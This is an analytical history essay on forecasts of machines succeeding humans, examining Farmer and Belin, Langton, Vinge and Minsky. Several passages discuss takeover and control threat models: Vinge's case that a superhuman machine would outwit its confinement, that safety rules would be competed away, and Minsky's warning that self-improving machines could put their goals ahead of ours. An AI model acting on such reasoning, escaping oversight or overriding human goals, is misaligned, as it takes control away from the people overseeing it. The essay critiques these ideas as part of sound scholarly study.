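Farmer and Belin expected artificial organisms to evolve much faster than natural ones, because they could pass on what they had acquired during their lives. In Darwinian evolution, an animal passes on its genes, but its trained muscles and its experience die with it. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had believed that animals could also pass on acquired traits, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked offspring.

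Farmer and Belin pointed out that human culture evolves roughly the way Lamarck wrongly thought giraffes did, because people can teach their discoveries to their children, who build on them. Farmer and Belin estimated that this had taken humanity from the beginnings of language to the moon in perhaps fifty thousand years. But the brain barely changed in that time, and it can absorb only so much of what a culture produces.

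Artificial organisms would remove this limit because they could improve their own hardware as well as their knowledge. In Farmer and Belin's version of the story, the giraffe realizes that a longer neck would be useful and engineers one into its offspring. At first, humans would do the engineering, as carmakers already do when they revise the blueprint for next year's model. Later, the machines could revise their own blueprints. (Minsky made a similar point about inheritance in 1994.)

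Deliberate design might be faster than waiting for chance improvements. Suppose a species needs ten improvements, one after another, and each turns up by chance about once in a thousand generations. Even if every improvement spreads immediately, all ten will take about ten thousand generations. A designer who knows which ten changes to make can put them all into the next generation.

The advantage depends on the designer knowing what a change will do. Farmer and Belin thought the main obstacle to redesigning living things was understanding the effects of a genetic change, because genes affect one another. They mentioned pigs that engineers had altered to produce better meat, but that became too unhealthy to be viable. A machine that understood its own program no better than those engineers understood pigs would have to guess at changes and test them. It could guess much faster than nature,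 but most of its guesses would be bad.

Farmer and Belin estimated how far computers were behind the brain, which Jastrow had not done. They assumed the brain had ten billion neurons, each switching at 100 bits per second, for a total of a trillion bits per second. Computing power had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate they expected computers to match the brain's raw power by about 2025. If their estimate of the brain's power was wrong by a factor of a thousand, the date would move by only twenty years. They thought software was much harder to predict, but that if it needed only a few conceptual breakthroughs, artificial life should fully emerge by the middle of the twenty-first century.

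### The duties of a creator

Farmer and Belin wrote that humans might be "the first species to create its own successor". They thought the successors could be cold and malevolent if people failed as creators. If people succeeded, the successors could be glorious beings, far wiser and more intelligent than humans, and future minds might remember humanity mainly for creating them.

They took their broad idea of evolution from Herbert Spencer, whom Moore had accused of treating "more evolved" as if it meant "better". They mostly avoided this mistake, because they thought artificial life could be either the ugliest disaster on Earth or humanity's most beautiful creation, depending on what people did. They came closer to making it when they suggested that great intelligence might lead to enlightened behavior that lower forms of life, such as humans, could not conceive of. People have little basis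 for expecting behavior they can't conceive of to be enlightened.

Farmer and Belin also tried to calm the fear of being replaced. No species has lasted forever, they wrote, and to shun artificial life without deeper thought showed "a shallow anthropocentrism". This went further than Jastrow's complaint that carbon chauvinists misjudged what was likely, because it criticized people's attitude toward what should happen. But the fact that species die out is no reason to be relaxed about human extinction, just as the fact that everyone dies is no reason to be careless about one's own safety.

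Farmer and Belin were most frightened by the military scenario. Armies would find artificial organisms useful for everything from battlefield robots to satellite warfare, and a war between artificial armies would end by destroying the people who had started it. The surviving machines might be even more hostile than their human ancestors. Farmer and Belin hoped for treaties before anyone built such weapons, because nuclear arsenals had proved hard to eliminate. Self-reproducing weapons might be impossible to eliminate even if everyone agreed to try.

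Even the happy outcome they described is partly sad. They compared it to Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End*, in which the children of Earth develop telepathy and become so much greater than their parents that the two generations are strangers. The parents are proud of what their children will do but sorry that they can't take part themselves.

Farmer and Belin therefore approved of succession on the condition that people make the successors well. It is less clear whether they also recommended it. They called artificial life an inevitability that people must shape "and set in motion in the proper direction". Something inevitable doesn't need anyone to set it in motion, so they probably meant that careful people should start before careless ones did, which would amount to a conditional recommendation to help succession along.

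Their own account of evolution raises a problem for this advice. They wrote that people would shape the drives of artificial organisms "at the outset, at least", but organisms that can rewrite their own blueprints can also rewrite those drives. A machine that cared about people would have a reason to preserve that concern, just as a loving parent would refuse a pill that ended their love. But copying errors could still weaken the concern, and versions that cared less might put more resources into reproducing and crowd out the rest. People's influence may fade sooner if artificial organisms evolve faster.

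### Langton as a vehicle

Christopher Langton, a Los Alamos computer scientist whom Farmer and Belin thanked for his comments, described the creator's role very differently. He told Wired, in an interview that Roszak quotes, that artificial forms of life "want to come into existence" and were using him as a vehicle for reproducing.

Langton had named the field. The journalist Kevin Kelly retells in *Out of Control* how Langton came to it. While working alone one night in a Boston hospital's computer room, Langton felt that something alive was watching him, and looked up to see a pattern copying itself on the screen. The computer was running the Game of Life, a cellular automaton like the ones Fredkin studied. Langton's job was to make a new computer imitate an old one so that the old programs would still run. He learned from this that a process could move from one machine to another, and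 he wondered whether life could move from carbon to silicon. He later wrote a self-copying pattern of only 94 symbols on an Apple II, and in 1987 he organized the first workshop on artificial life.

Langton's remark can't be literally true, because nothing can want anything before it exists. Novelists say similar things about characters who insist on doing something, and the remark may fairly describe how the work felt. Butler had already imagined machines that relied on people to reproduce. In his remark, Langton doesn't predict what will happen to humans or claim that artificial life would be better than they are.

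Langton's remark makes the researcher sound less responsible. If artificial life is using him, whether to build it no longer sounds like his decision, whereas Farmer and Belin wanted researchers to treat that decision as their own. The remark is poor evidence that Langton favored succession, but anyone who took it literally might stop asking whether to build artificial life.

### Vinge's argument

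Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, is the clearest case of someone who predicted succession without welcoming it. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. Shortly afterward, he wrote, "the human era will be ended".

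Vinge saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might "wake up" and surpass people, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge was right that having several routes was a reason for confidence, but he also said that the first three depended largely on better hardware. If each of the four had a 30% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would work would be 76%. If the three that depended on hardware succeeded or failed together, it would fall to 51%.

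Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising such things within thirty years.

Vinge based his account of what would happen next on Good's argument that a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one. He also noted that animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection does, while humans can try out solutions in their heads thousands of times faster. By analogy, superhuman minds would try out solutions much faster still, so changes that people had expected to take a million years might come within a century. Vinge called this event the Singularity, a point at which people must discard their existing models of the world.

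Vinge took seriously the possibility that machines would never surpass human intelligence. At a workshop in August 1992 on how to build a thinking machine, most participants thought that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. But a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might be ten billion times too weak. If the minority was right, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, and he thought people would probably remember that period as a golden age.

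Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could stop it, even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids an advance only ensures that somebody else will get it first.

That last claim seems too strong. Vinge also argued, against Good, that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Governments that believed this would see no advantage in building the machine first, and a treaty would be in each one's interest. His argument for the claim works better for the less capable machines built along the way. Each improved machine is still a useful tool, and nobody knows which improvement will produce a machine that humans can't use as a tool. Governments could therefore race past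 the danger point without deciding to. Stopping would be difficult but not impossible, and fear could still lead them to stop well before that point.

Vinge didn't think people could keep such a machine locked up either. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. In the hour the masters spend considering a piece of helpful advice, the prisoner would have 114 years to plan the next one. The alternative was to build rules into the machine's mind. But he expected any rules strict enough to be safe to make the machine less capable, and he thought competition would then favor the more dangerous models.

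Vinge thought the world could be "pretty bad" after machines surpassed human intelligence. Humanity might die out, and he wasn't sure this was the most frightening possibility. He imagined minds of roughly human ability working as components of larger ones, some doing nothing but processing signals. He liked Good's rule that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, but found it hard to say what the superiors would gain by following it.

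Vinge dreaded succession more than the other forecasters did, but he was not entirely resigned to it. He wrote that "we are the initiators" and that even a large avalanche starts with something small, which people might be able to place with care. He suggested more work on what he called intelligence amplification, such as letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments and building better links between brains and machines. He said that such projects would advance people toward the Singularity by a different path. They would bring one form of succession closer, but he hoped that people could take part in it.

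Vinge admitted that amplifying human intelligence might not be safer than building artificial minds. Amplifying a few people would create "a rather sinister elite", and because evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

### Where the four differ

Shannon expected machines that could think as well as people by 2001, Farmer and Belin expected computers with the brain's raw power by about 2025, and Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Langton gave no date in his remark, but he shared the assumption that what matters about life or mind can exist in silicon. Despite the similar forecasts and shared assumption, their reactions differed. Shannon cheered, Farmer and Belin talked about duty, and Vinge would have been more comfortable considering these events from a thousand years away.

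Their attitudes differed partly because they disagreed about whether people would keep any influence over what they made. Shannon thought machines wouldn't take over as long as people built them. Farmer and Belin thought people could shape artificial organisms at the beginning, and Vinge hoped at most to influence how the transition started. Shannon might have been less enthusiastic if he had shared Vinge's opinion about control, so we can infer little from his enthusiasm about how he would have felt about a future in which people had no control.

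Vinge worried about more than control. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version of his essay for the magazine Whole Earth Review, also described the best outcome he could imagine. Humans would become their own successors, treat unaltered people kindly, and live as long as the universe lasted. Even then, he wrote, a mind that never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might eventually have little fellow feeling for the person it had been. He thought this world would fulfill many of humanity's happiest dreams but also look a lot like his worst case. His reason was that minds could copy and merge parts of themselves, and ordinary ideas of good and evil assume separate people.

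## Marvin Minsky's "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?", 1994

In the best future Vinge could imagine, humans became their own successors. Marvin Minsky made that prospect the center of his article for the October 1994 issue of Scientific American, and was far more cheerful about it. He began with the wish to live longer and know more, and turned to robots only after explaining why the human body and brain would have to be replaced. He justified the early steps by their benefits to the person who took them, but by the end he was also discussing minds that had never belonged to a human.

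### Why bodies wear out and wisdom runs short

Minsky took his figures on life span from the pathologist Roy Walford. The average was about 22 years in ancient Rome, 50 in developed countries in 1900 and 75 in the United States of the 1990s, but in each period hardly anyone lived past about 115. Medicine had helped more people reach old age but had not raised this upper limit.

Minsky blamed natural selection for limited lifespans. Descendants multiply with each generation, so genes that make animals breed early spread faster than genes that keep them alive late. Suppose two equally large families of animals double in size, one every 20 years and the other every 30. After 300 years, the faster family has had 15 doublings and the slower one 10, so it is 32 times as large. Genes that add healthy decades after the young have grown up don't help a family grow faster, and they may do harm if the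 old compete with the young. Minsky mentioned an octopus that starves itself after spawning but lives twice as long if a certain gland is removed. He thought humans outlive other primates because human babies are so helpless that they need grandparents as well as parents.

Minsky argued that even if every disease were cured, people would still face what he called "wearing out". Cells make random chemical mistakes in too many ways for any simple scheme to correct, and the genes contain no map of the finished body to check repairs against. Computers often store spare copies of their most important programs and compare them. Minsky supposed that animals had never evolved anything similar because error correction would stop mutation and so prevent their descendants from adapting. That explanation is doubtful, because a species evolves through mutations in eggs and sperm, and an animal could check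 its other cells without affecting those. His earlier point, that natural selection does little to maintain a body that has finished breeding, better explains the lack of backups.

Minsky concluded that biology could not bring about the future he wanted. He estimated that people differ from chimpanzees by a few thousand genes, and that perhaps a hundred of these explain why people live longer. But he saw no guarantee that changing another hundred genes would add a century to human life.

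Minsky also thought that humans had stopped getting wiser. He asked whether Einstein was a better scientist than Newton or Archimedes, and whether any recent playwright had topped Shakespeare or Euripides. These comparisons are weak evidence, because people who admire ancient wisdom are looking at the part that lasted, and Einstein understood things about gravity that Newton didn't. But Minsky's argument requires only that brains are finite and slow, and that schooling can't do much about it. He wrote that even the best prodigies learn no more than twice as fast as everyone else.

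### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Minsky described hearts as pumps, muscles and bones as motors and beams, and digestive systems as chemical reactors, and he expected engineers to find substitutes for all of them. But he thought someone who exchanged her brain for another would not remain the same person, because she would lose the knowledge and processes that made up her identity. He suggested replacing worn-out parts of the brain with cultured fetal cells and retraining the new parts. This would not restore lost knowledge, but he thought that might matter little, because the brain probably stores each piece of knowledge in several places.

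Minsky's reason for rejecting a transplant also gives a test for everything later in the article. A person survives a procedure if enough of her knowledge and ways of thinking survive it. Suppose she has a hundred operations over the years, and each destroys 1% of what she still remembers from before the first. She will end up with about 37% of those memories. Minsky expected smaller losses, and people forget most of their early childhood without becoming somebody else. Still, whether she survives the replacement of every part of her brain depends on how much the surgeons save.

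Minsky thought improvements would follow repairs. He imagined millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves that joins the two halves of the brain, through which people could add abilities that biology had never provided.

His own theory of the brain suggests that this would be harder than he made it sound. Minsky (1996), in *Chapter 8 "Smart Machines"*, an excerpt on the website Edge from a book of the previous year, called each part of the brain a kludge, an engineer's word for a makeshift repair. He suspected that many parts had evolved to correct the deficiencies of older ones. If so, improving one part could upset the parts that compensate for it. Someone who has walked for thirty years with one leg slightly short has a spine and hips that allow for it, and a surgeon who evens up the legs may give him a bad back. (The chapter is about how minds work,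 and Minsky made no forecast there about machines succeeding people.)

Copying a brain without improving it avoids this difficulty. Minsky argued that a copy would not need every detail, because each system in a living thing has evolved to be insensitive to most of what goes on inside the smaller systems it depends on. It would be enough to reproduce each part's important effects on the others. An artificial heart, for example, has to move blood at the right rate, but it doesn't have to beat. It's harder to say which of a brain's effects are important. An employer would be more likely than a spouse to accept a copy that did its job well but no longer found anything funny.

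### Four calculations

Minsky relied on nanotechnology, the attempt to build things by placing each atom and molecule precisely. He supported the idea with several short calculations, which are all correct under his stated assumptions.

| What Minsky estimated | His assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to build a brain | a trillion parts; a million machines, each adding 1,000 parts a second | 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes |
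| Growth of a self-copying machine | every machine makes one copy a week | about 1.07 billion machines after 30 weeks |
| What a person can learn in a lifetime | 2 bits a second, 12 hours a day, for 100 years | about 3.16 billion bits |
| How long a year feels to a fast mind | thinking a million times faster than a person | a year's thought in about 32 seconds |

A single machine working at a thousand parts a second would need almost 32 years to build the brain, so the short time depends entirely on using a million of them. The estimate also assumes that the machines never get in one another's way or run out of parts. Minsky's figure of a trillion parts was fairly low, since he later put the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, at 100 trillion. With one part for each synapse, the job would take about 28 hours, which hardly changes the conclusion. Another hundredfold error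 would hardly change it either.

Building a brain would be easier than getting the plans for it, however, and Minsky set that problem aside with the phrase "even with the necessary knowledge". To build a general-purpose brain, engineers would need to understand how brains work. To copy a particular person's brain, they would also need to find out the state of trillions of synapses, presumably without killing the person. Minsky did not estimate how long that would take.

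The self-copying machine would supply the workforce. If the number of machines doubled every week, there would be a million after 20 weeks and a billion after 30, so Minsky's estimate of less than a year for a billion was cautious. After 52 weeks there would be about 4.5 quadrillion. This assumes that each copy starts copying itself at once and that energy and raw materials never run short. If copying took a month instead of a week, reaching a billion would still take only two and a half years. It is harder to say what would make the machines stop copying themselves.

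Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research, made the estimate of memory. He reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and later took memory tests. Over any long period, nobody learned and kept more than about two bits a second, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is 86,400 bits in a twelve-hour day. The lifetime total is about 395 megabytes, which would fit on a compact disc. The complete works of Shakespeare come to about 130 million bits, so learning them by heart at that rate would take just over four years.

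The experiments measured what people could show they remembered. Someone learning to ski may learn a great deal that she could never report. Minsky conceded that nobody had good estimates for skills, though he saw no reason to think they weren't similarly limited. The total also leaves out whatever a brain is born with, so it does not show that a person would fit on a disc. By Minsky's own test of identity, the disc would at best hold a person's knowledge, without the processes that use it.

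Minsky's figures are also hard to reconcile with his claim that people will at some point need more brain capacity. At one bit per synapse, filling 100 trillion synapses at Landauer's rate would take about three million years. Memory would be full after a century only if each bit used about 30,000 synapses, and Minsky himself thought the synapses left plenty of room. His figures do support his complaint that people learn slowly, which suggests that someone who wanted to know more should seek faster learning before a bigger memory.

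### Minds a million times faster

Minsky wrote that half a minute might seem as long as a year, and an hour as long as a lifetime, to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a person. At that speed, an hour would seem like about 114 years, as it did for Vinge's prisoner. Minsky based the figure of a million on computer chips, in which events already happened millions of times faster than in brain cells.

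The million-fold figure compares a single step in a chip with a single step in a nerve cell, but a thought takes many steps, and a brain has billions of cells working at once. If a machine needed a thousand steps to do what the brain does in one, it would still think a thousand times faster than a person, and half a minute would seem to it like about eight hours.

A mind that thought a million times faster than a human would spend most of its time waiting. If it asked a person a question and the answer took ten seconds, the wait would feel like almost four months, so it would have trouble staying friends with anyone who still had an ordinary brain. An experiment that took a day would feel like 2,700 years. This might not matter for mathematics, but a mind that needed to grow a crop or observe a planet could not speed up either one, so it would not make discoveries a million times faster in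 every subject.

Minsky expected the objection that such beings could never exist because machines will always lack some vital ingredient, such as consciousness or a soul. He had no patience with this argument, and wrote that every book claiming to prove it assumed what it set out to prove, the existence of a magical spark with no detectable properties. He thought human thinking had many ingredients, and that every machine built by then lacked dozens or hundreds of them.

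The ingredient he discussed most was the ability to switch methods. A typical program of the time represented its knowledge in only one way, such as if-then rules, and broke down when that failed. People keep several representations of the same thing and try another when they get stuck. He wrote that if you saw a machine do that, you would certainly think it was conscious.

Perhaps you would, but you might be wrong. The failure of proofs that machines can't be conscious doesn't show that a particular machine is conscious. Minsky's forecast doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious, just as Jastrow's didn't depend on his machines' drives, but the question matters a great deal to someone about to replace her own brain.

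### "Us" and "them"

Minsky considered whether machines would have replaced people once people had replaced every part of themselves. He declined to separate "us" from "them" and preferred to regard the machines as "mind children".

Saying that people will survive as machines is a different reply from saying that machines will be their children. If a woman replaces her brain bit by bit and survives, the resulting machine is the woman herself, not her mind child. Parents don't expect to go on living as their children, even though they love them and sometimes die for them, so a machine that is her child is somebody else, and she may well be dead.

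Minsky shifted more than once from replacing people's brains to creating new minds. He introduced the million-fold speed as a feature of "replacement bodies and brains", but two sentences later he attributed it to mind children that people would design. By the time he discussed ethics, he had moved from the aging reader with the failing heart to building new brains that need not start out as ignorant as a baby's.

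Suppose a woman of ninety is losing her memory, and surgeons offer her an implant that will hold what she still knows and let her learn again. She has an excellent reason to accept, and hardly anyone else has a reason to object. Now suppose they offer instead to build a new mind that will know everything she knew and think much faster, but she will still die when she otherwise would have. She wanted the implant because she would be there to use it, and that reason doesn't apply to the new mind. She might still want it built so that somebody can finish her research, or because it would be happy. But these are separate reasons, and other people now have a claim to be consulted, since they will have to live with the new mind.

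Conversely, someone who wants brilliant new physicists to exist, and doesn't care who they are, has no particular reason to pay for implants for the elderly.

Minsky could have answered that the line is too blurred to matter. Someone who has kept growing for a thousand years may have less in common with her younger self than with a mind child that grew up in her house. Vinge had a similar worry. This is a good argument about someone that old, but it doesn't apply to the woman with the implant, who is plainly still herself, or to a machine that engineers assemble from parts and switch on.

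Minsky had earlier taken a narrower view of identity. In a May 1993 interview, he told Horgan that he would love to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma felt when playing. But he thought that to feel it he would need all of Ma's memories, and would then have become Ma and stopped being Minsky. In the 1994 article, Minsky imagined a scheme that would review his mind and the reader's and compile a new one from both. By his reasoning about Ma, the merged mind would be neither Minsky nor the reader.

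Minsky's remark about "us" and "them" is best taken as advice about attitude. He wrote that he *preferred* Moravec's way of looking at the machines, and people who regard new minds as family may well treat them better. But he needed the distinction himself when he asked who should decide the attributes of the mind children, since that question arises only if the people deciding are not the ones who will have the attributes.

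### An audience that did not want to live longer

Minsky claimed that no popular ethical system, humanist or religious, had shown it could meet even existing challenges. He asked how many people should live on Earth, what sorts of people they should be and how they should share the space. He also asked what mind children should know, how many to produce and who should decide.

Minsky gave no example of an ethical system failing to answer one of these questions. Philosophers had argued about how many people there should be since at least the nineteenth century, though his claim was about "popular" systems, and their arguments never became popular. If he was right, that could be a reason to delay making mind children, just as a family that has no idea how to bring up a child might wait to have one. He never asked whether to make mind children at all, although zero is a possible answer to "how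 many", as Clarke had pointed out about people.

One passage gives a reason to welcome successors who are not changed humans. Minsky complained that traditional ethics treats individuals as the only things of value. He wanted to consider larger beings too, such as cultures, which he called superpersons, and the sciences. If a science has value of its own, machines that carried it on would preserve something valuable even if every human scientist had died. Minsky didn't argue that science has such value, and this reason will not persuade readers who think science matters because people enjoy it and benefit from it.

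Minsky also reported that at least three quarters of the audience members he asked felt that human life spans were already too long. They wondered whether living 500 years would be boring, and what it would be like to outlive all their friends. His scientist friends mostly disagreed, and said they had enough problems to solve to fill many centuries.

Minsky gave neither the number of people nor the wording of the question, so the figure can't be used to estimate public opinion. It's also about long life, and doesn't show what the audiences thought of machines taking over. He doubted the reasons they gave. He suspected that they secretly feared they did not deserve to live so long, and he wondered whether people with so little to lose might be dangerous. But boredom and the loss of friends are good reasons not to want a very long life, and nothing he reported suggests that his listeners were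 hiding others.

Minsky thought there was more merit in the worry that the old have to die so that the young can weed out their worn-out ideas. He answered that if humans are near their intellectual limits, new generations won't reach the larger ideas either. That shows why replacing old people with young ones isn't enough, but it doesn't show that very old minds would give up bad ideas. The year before, he had told Horgan that much of what was wrong with science came from people's tendency to keep doing whatever they have learned to do well, which is a reason to doubt that they would. In the article, he also warned against large systems that get locked into forms that resist further growth, and a science whose leading figures never retired might become one.

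The poll makes it harder to avoid talking about "us" and "them". Minsky expected most people to fear the change and others to go ahead with it. If three quarters declined and one quarter accepted, and those who accepted came to think a million times faster, the people who declined would not have turned themselves into anything. They would see a different and far more capable group take over, even though its members had once been people like them.

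### Forecast and recommendation

Minsky answered the title's question in the last paragraph, writing, "Yes, but they will be our children." The "yes" is a confident prediction, though he put no date on it. The rest of the sentence is meant to reassure, and together with his preference for Moravec's attitude, it is reasonable evidence that he approved of machines succeeding humanity.

Minsky then wrote that people owe their minds to the lives and deaths of every creature that took part in evolution, and that "our job" is to see that all this work does not end in meaningless waste. He didn't specify how to do this. He probably didn't think keeping humanity alive and biological would be enough, because a few lines earlier he had regretted that people as they are remain cut off from "oceans of wisdom". He seems to have meant that humans should go beyond their present limits, which would require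 changing themselves, building something better or both.

The argument from evolution doesn't support any of these. A trilobite that died 400 million years ago was not working toward anything, and what people do now doesn't make its death more or less of a waste. Earlier in the article, Minsky noted that biologists spent a century training themselves not to see purposes in evolution, and suggested that this rule might have to change because people could now design systems with explicit goals. That is fair for the systems people design, but it doesn't give a purpose to the creatures that came before.

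Minsky clearly recommended repairing and extending living people, and his reasons support this well, at least for those who want longer lives. He assumed that people would also make new minds, and he apparently liked the idea, but he gave much less support for it. He did not recommend that anyone die to make room for the new minds.

### Two versions of the text

The lightly revised version on Minsky's web page makes the same argument and ends with the same three thoughts, but a few of the changes affect how bold or worried he sounds.

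After describing machines that copy themselves, Minsky told the magazine's readers to "maintain control over those things (such as ourselves)" that might be able to reproduce. In his own text, he advised only taking care when dealing with them. An editor may have strengthened the sentence, or Minsky may have softened it later, so the magazine's wording is not reliable evidence that he wanted humans to stay in charge. Both versions include the parenthetical joke that counts humans among the dangerous self-copiers.

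Minsky's own text expresses more confidence about the technology than the magazine version. It states that atomically precise parts "will" lead to computers as small as synapses, where the magazine has "could". It also has a heading, "The Failures of Ethics", that the magazine lacks, and it mentions "informal polls" where the magazine mentions only individuals he spoke with.

The magazine's additions give conflicting impressions of Minsky's forecast. The line under the title is about changed humans, the "we" who will live longer once we have engineered replacement bodies and brains. But the pictures included robots that had never been people: Cog, a robot under construction at MIT that its makers hoped would learn as an infant does, and a design for a robot with branching hands. A reader who skimmed the page could easily have concluded that Minsky expected separate machines to inherit the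 Earth.

### The remark about pets

The most famous remark about machine successors credited to Minsky is much older than the 1994 essay and far less cheerful. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a Life magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

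In context, the remark is a warning. Darrach had just described computers running the economy and the nuclear defenses. He reported Minsky's view that the problem of control had to be solved before anyone put computers in charge of such systems. Unplugging them would not be an option by then, because switching off a system that runs the economy would be like cutting off the country's food. According to the article, Minsky also said he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon. Yet when Darrach asked whether evolution in circuits had replaced evolution in protoplasm, Minsky supposedly smiled and replied "And why not?", adding that the brain was only a computer made of meat.

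Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, collected good reasons to distrust Darrach's article. Bert Raphael, one of the makers of the robot Shakey, told McCorduck that Darrach had never seen the demonstration he described, and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the robot was almost ready to explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

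Minsky's denials are best documented for a different quotation, that machines would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. According to Muehlhauser, the historian Daniel Crevier reported that Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and in an interview published in 1997 Minsky called it "made up". His signed writing from the period is also optimistic, but it supports his denial. In 1961 he said that machines *may* surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation, which is much longer than eight years.

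McCorduck also mentions a long rebuttal in which Minsky denied quotations in the article, but Muehlhauser had not found a copy by 2016, so it's unclear whether Minsky denied the line about pets. He may have said it, or something like it. McCorduck remembered Fredkin making a similar remark. Fredkin and Minsky were friends at MIT, so it could have been a common joke there that Darrach attributed to Minsky, the better known of the two. The quotation is therefore not reliable evidence of Minsky's views.

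Darrach ended with a blunter statement from another researcher, Ross Quillian, who hoped that people and the ultimate machines could work together but said that, if forced to choose, he would be loyal to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose. If Darrach quoted him correctly, Quillian still distinguished "us" from "them" and was prepared to side with "them", which goes much further than Minsky did in 1994.

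### Warnings from the 1980s

In *Why People Think Computers Can't*, Minsky (1982) mostly argued that nobody yet knew enough about minds to say what machines could never do. He pointed out that a 1961 program got an A on an MIT calculus exam with only about a hundred facts, while it took until about 1970 to build one that could see and stack children's blocks. He thought that much expert thinking is simpler than ordinary play, so he expected common sense to be the hard part and to take a long time to achieve.

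Toward the end of the paper, Minsky considered machines that could examine their own workings and use what they learned to improve themselves. "This might not be so wise to do," he wrote, but he saw why people might do it anyway. A robot on a long and important task needs to know what it can and cannot finish, and a machine that has to solve new kinds of problems may need to understand how it solves the old ones. Efforts to make a machine reliable could therefore also give it the ability to change itself.

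In 1982, Minsky thought it lucky that future generations would decide whether to build machines somehow better than people. He was sure they wouldn't do so without good reasons, but he neither approved nor disapproved of the idea himself. By 1994 he was telling his own generation that it was time to think about its "new emerging identities", though he still left most of the questions about mind children open.

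Minsky's starkest warning is in *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, a working draft from October 1984. He expected people to stop writing programs in detail and instead tell computers what they wanted. He saw this as dangerous, because the more freedom a servant has in choosing how to fulfil a wish, the easier it is for the servant to misread it. His examples were old stories, such as the Sorcerer's Apprentice and *The Monkey's Paw*, in which wishes come true in horrible ways.

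Minsky added that people don't have clear wishes to hand over. Their wants are mixed and often conflict, he wrote, though they like to think they know what they want and just can't express it. He joked that anyone with three wishes from a genie would use the first to ask what to wish for.

Minsky saw the "ultimate risk" in goal-achieving programs that could make themselves steadily more powerful. He wrote that the slightest accident of careless design would be enough for such machines "to place their goals ahead of ours". He noted that the goals might even seem kind, as in the science-fiction story whose robots protect people from themselves.

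Ten years earlier, Minsky had feared that machines' goals would override ours, which assumes a division between "us" and "them". "Will Robots Inherit the Earth?" discusses machines a million times faster than people, but it comes close to that fear only in one sentence about self-copying devices, which includes a joke. Minsky may not have changed his mind, since he may have thought that people who gradually became machines would keep their own goals. But this answers the fear only for changed humans. A mind child that engineers design from scratch gets its goals from the design, and he had said that a small accident there would be enough for its goals to override ours.

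### Stupid chimpanzees

Minsky endorsed machine succession most strongly in a 1993 conversation with Horgan. He said that machines would soon surpass people as scientists, and Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science. "You're a racist, in other words," Minsky said. Horgan looked for signs of irony and found none. Minsky also called humans "dressed up chimpanzees" and said that the important thing was to grow, not to remain "in our own present stupid state". According to Horgan, Minsky thought people should dedicate themselves to creating beings smarter than they are.

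The charge of racism is fair against somebody who thinks a proof is worse because a machine found it. But another person may care about human science because she wants to understand the universe herself. The scientists who told Minsky that they could use many more centuries also wanted to find things out themselves, and discoveries made by new machine scientists would not satisfy that wish.

Horgan had been warned that Minsky liked to make outrageous remarks, so one heated exchange would not prove much. But Minsky said something similar in a much calmer interview with Discover, after he had published *The Emotion Machine* (2006). He said that humans were not the end of evolution, and that there was no point in making just another person when you could make one that does things people can't. He probably made the insult for effect, but he sincerely wanted to see smarter beings.

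The reasons he gave Discover for building smart robots were mostly about human needs. An aging population would want them to do the housework and grow the vegetables. Better physicists and engineers might be able to help if the sun died or people wrecked the planet, and without them "our culture could disappear". Robots that do the housework would be serving people, not inheriting the Earth from them. Of these reasons, only the worry about culture would still apply if no people were left.

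The interviewer finally asked how a perfect artificial brain would differ from a real one. Minsky said that it wouldn't die, and that he thought people should get rid of death. But an artificial brain would only save people from death if they managed to move into it.

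## How the forecasts compare with events up to 2026

Most of what the forecasters said can't be checked against events up to 2026. Turing allowed a thousand years for machines to overtake people, Jastrow allowed a million years for the new species he predicted to evolve, and Minsky didn't say when robots would inherit the Earth. But some claims were specific enough to check.

| Forecaster | Claim | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
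|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | an ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 | did not happen |
| Jastrow, 1978 | computer power grows tenfold every eight years | continuing | grew faster |
| Jastrow, 1978 | silicon begins to match the brain's reasoning power | 1990s | did not happen |
| Jastrow, 1978 | a message from another civilization | 1993 to 1998 | none |
| Shannon, 1984 | a program becomes world chess champion | 2001 | a program beat the champion in 1997 |
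| Shannon, 1984 | a program proves the Riemann hypothesis | 2001 | happened in 2026 |
| Farmer and Belin, 1990 | computers match the brain's raw power | about 2025 | happened early, on their estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | still open |
| Minsky, 1994 | a lifetime's memory fits on one chip | about 2004 | happened on time |
| Minsky, 1994 | human lives end near 115 years | no date | one person reached 122 |

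Good's failed forecast counts against him less than it seems to, because he gave only a probability. If someone calls ten things 60% likely, about four should fail to happen.

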